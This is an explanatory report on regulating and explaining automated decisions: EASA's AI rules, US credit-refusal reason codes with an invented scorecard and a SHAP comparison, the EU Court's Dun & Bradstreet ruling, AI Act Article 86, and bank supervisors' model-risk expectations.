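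*EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation. That proposal had not appeared by 10 September 2026, when *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that comments on the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. EASA intends to cover airports, so its rules could eventually apply to systems like Oslo's.

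In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of the next version of its concept paper, which adds more autonomous systems and further AI techniques. Comments were due by 12 August.

The EU's general law on AI, the AI Act, affects aviation indirectly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* amends the EU's civil aviation law so that new aviation rules on AI safety components must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Aviation authorities still handle certification and enforcement.

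### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before machine learning became common in lending. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, and from Regulation B, which sets out the details. A lender normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses credit, it must either state its reasons or explain how to request them.

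A lender's reasons for rejecting an applicant must be specific and must be the principal ones. The lender cannot say only that the applicant failed to reach the required score. But the regulation's official commentary allows a lender to name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender does not have to tell applicants what change would get them approved.

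Lenders call these standard reasons "reason codes." The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose them for a scorecard. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who narrowly passed, or with the average among all applicants. The factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average become the reasons.

An invented scorecard with a pass mark of 600 shows that the two methods can disagree:

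| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants | Shortfall against those who just passed | Shortfall against all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 190 | 200 | 235 | 10 | **45** |
| Card debt as a share of the limit | 120 | 145 | 150 | **25** | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 130 | 132 | 140 | 2 | 10 |
| Recent credit applications | 130 | 128 | 135 | −2 | 5 |
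| **Total** | **570** | **605** | **660** | **35** | **90** |

The applicant lost the most points on card debt when compared with people who just passed, but on the payment record when compared with all applicants. The commentary permits both answers. A notice would probably include both reasons if there were only four factors. But if there were dozens of factors and the notice had room for four, the choice of comparison group could decide whether the applicant hears about a particular factor.

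In a scorecard like this one, each shortfall equals the factor's interventional SHAP attribution with the sign reversed, if the comparison group is the baseline. The method recommended in the commentary is therefore a simple form of feature attribution that predates SHAP by decades.

A complicated model has no separate points to compare, so a lender that uses one can calculate attributions instead. The lender chooses a comparison group, calculates each input's attribution and adds together the attributions of related inputs, such as several measures of card debt. It then discards the factors that helped the applicant and translates the largest of the rest into reason codes. The result depends on both the comparison group and the attribution method, since methods often disagree about which factors matter most.

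The commentary requires reasons to relate to factors that the lender actually scored. A lender that used conditional SHAP could therefore give a false reason, because this version of SHAP can attribute part of a prediction to an input that the model ignores.

In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that writes Regulation B, warned lenders that the duty to give reasons applies even if a model is too complicated for them to understand. It added that explanations produced after the fact only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to confirm their accuracy. In a 2023 circular, it warned lenders against picking the closest item on a sample form if that item did not reflect the real reason. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit because of where they shopped would probably need to be more specific than "purchasing history".

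The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so lenders cannot count on its guidance staying the same. But the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so it does not depend on the circulars.

### The EU Court's ruling on credit assessments

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right for a credit assessment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025.

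The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract for 10 euros a month. The company relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had judged the customer not creditworthy enough. The customer asked the agency how it had reached this result, and the dispute over how much it had to disclose reached the Court.

The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to the customer's data. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The Court linked this to the GDPR's right to challenge an automated decision, which is hard to use without knowing how the decision was made.

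The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell customers how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. An applicant may learn from an American reason code only that card debt counted against them, whereas the information the Court described would show them how much less debt would have led to approval. But the Court left the national court to decide what is enough, so the ruling does not oblige lenders to provide counterfactuals.

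If a company objects that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much to disclose. National law cannot automatically exempt trade secrets from disclosure.

This GDPR right applies when the decision is fully automated, but companies cannot avoid it just by adding a human reviewer. According to Cutter's *Explain Yourself*, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The Court had also ruled in an earlier case that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it. A lender whose staff always follow the score may therefore owe the same explanation as one with no staff involved.

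### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR right does not, because it also applies when a human makes the final decision using the output of a high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must then explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. *EU AI Act Article 86*, from agentliability-eu.pages.dev, points out that this duty does not fall on the company that built the model.

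The Act lists credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use, but the entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A person refused a loan because of a credit score could therefore rely on Article 86, but a customer whose payment was blocked by a fraud model generally could not, even if the payment was legitimate.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page warns that when nobody can find out why an AI system made a decision, it may be difficult to tell whether the system has treated someone unfairly. An explanation of one decision can help, but often isn't enough by itself. A loan applicant may learn that card debt was the main reason for the lender's decision without learning whether the lender treats similar applicants the same way.

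The starting date of Article 86 is not entirely clear. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed many duties for high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. The amended *Article 113* refers to the first three sections of Chapter III, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that duties the amendment does not specifically address keep their original dates.

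On that reading, people have had the right since August 2026. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A lender could therefore argue that none of its systems is high-risk until December 2027. Until a court or the Commission settles the question, an applicant refused by a fully automated system has a safer claim under the GDPR. Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

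### What bank supervisors expect

Bank supervisors, by contrast, want to know whether a bank understands its models well enough to avoid large losses or widespread unfair treatment. Many supervisors' approach goes back to guidance that the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011. The two agencies asked banks to have people who did not build a model examine whether its design made sense, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what later happened. Explanations can help these reviewers examine the design, but they can compare predictions with outcomes without them.

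More recent guidance treats poor explainability as one risk among several. Under rules from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority that took effect in May 2024, banks may consider a model's explainability when rating its complexity, and riskier models get closer scrutiny. Canada's financial supervisor published a guideline in September 2025 that explicitly covers AI models and applies from May 2027. It also scales controls to each model's risk.

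The Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, published *Managing explanations* in September 2025. The paper describes explainability as essential for accountability and consumer trust, but warns that existing techniques can be inaccurate, unstable or misleading. The mathematical results and retraining studies showed the same weaknesses. The paper also reports that global requirements for managing model risk are mostly high-level, and that only a few national authorities have issued specific guidance.

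The paper proposes that supervisors openly accept a trade-off between explainability and performance. A bank could use a model that is hard to explain if the model performed better and the bank controlled the risks in other ways. If a model determines how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could allow it only for certain kinds of risk, or set a minimum capital requirement that applies even when the model's result is lower. Such a minimum resembles an aviation operating limit because it contains the damage from a bad output whether or not anyone can explain that output.

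Supervisors endorse explanations less strongly than the rules on refusing credit imply. A supervisor can accept a model that nobody fully understands if its record is good and its errors are contained, but a lender that used the same model to refuse loans would still owe each American applicant accurate, specific reasons.

### One refusal, different explanations

*What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, distinguishes between staff who use an AI system, people affected by its decisions, and auditors. These groups need different information, and the guidance adds that each may need a different level of detail.

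Suppose a lender refuses an applicant because its records show card debt at 80 percent of the limit. The applicant paid off most of the debt four months ago, and the true figure is 30 percent. The lender's notice gives "card debt as a share of the limit" as the principal reason. This reason is specific and correctly describes what the model scored, so the notice could meet the American duty.

The notice gives the applicant a hint but omits the 80 percent figure, which would reveal the mistake immediately. A counterfactual such as "approval would have required card debt below 50 percent" would be more useful, because the applicant could reply that the debt was already at 30 percent.

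Before refusing the loan, the officer needed a warning that the record was four months old. That would have prompted a check, whereas the size of the factor's attribution would not have given the officer reason to doubt the record.

To find out how many other applicants the lender had refused because of old records, an auditor would need the stored inputs, the dates of the records, the model version and the results for thousands of cases. That file could expose the fault in the whole system, but it would be useless to a loan officer with ten minutes per application. Sending the applicant the model's full formula and every step of its calculation would not provide the explanation that the EU Court requires.
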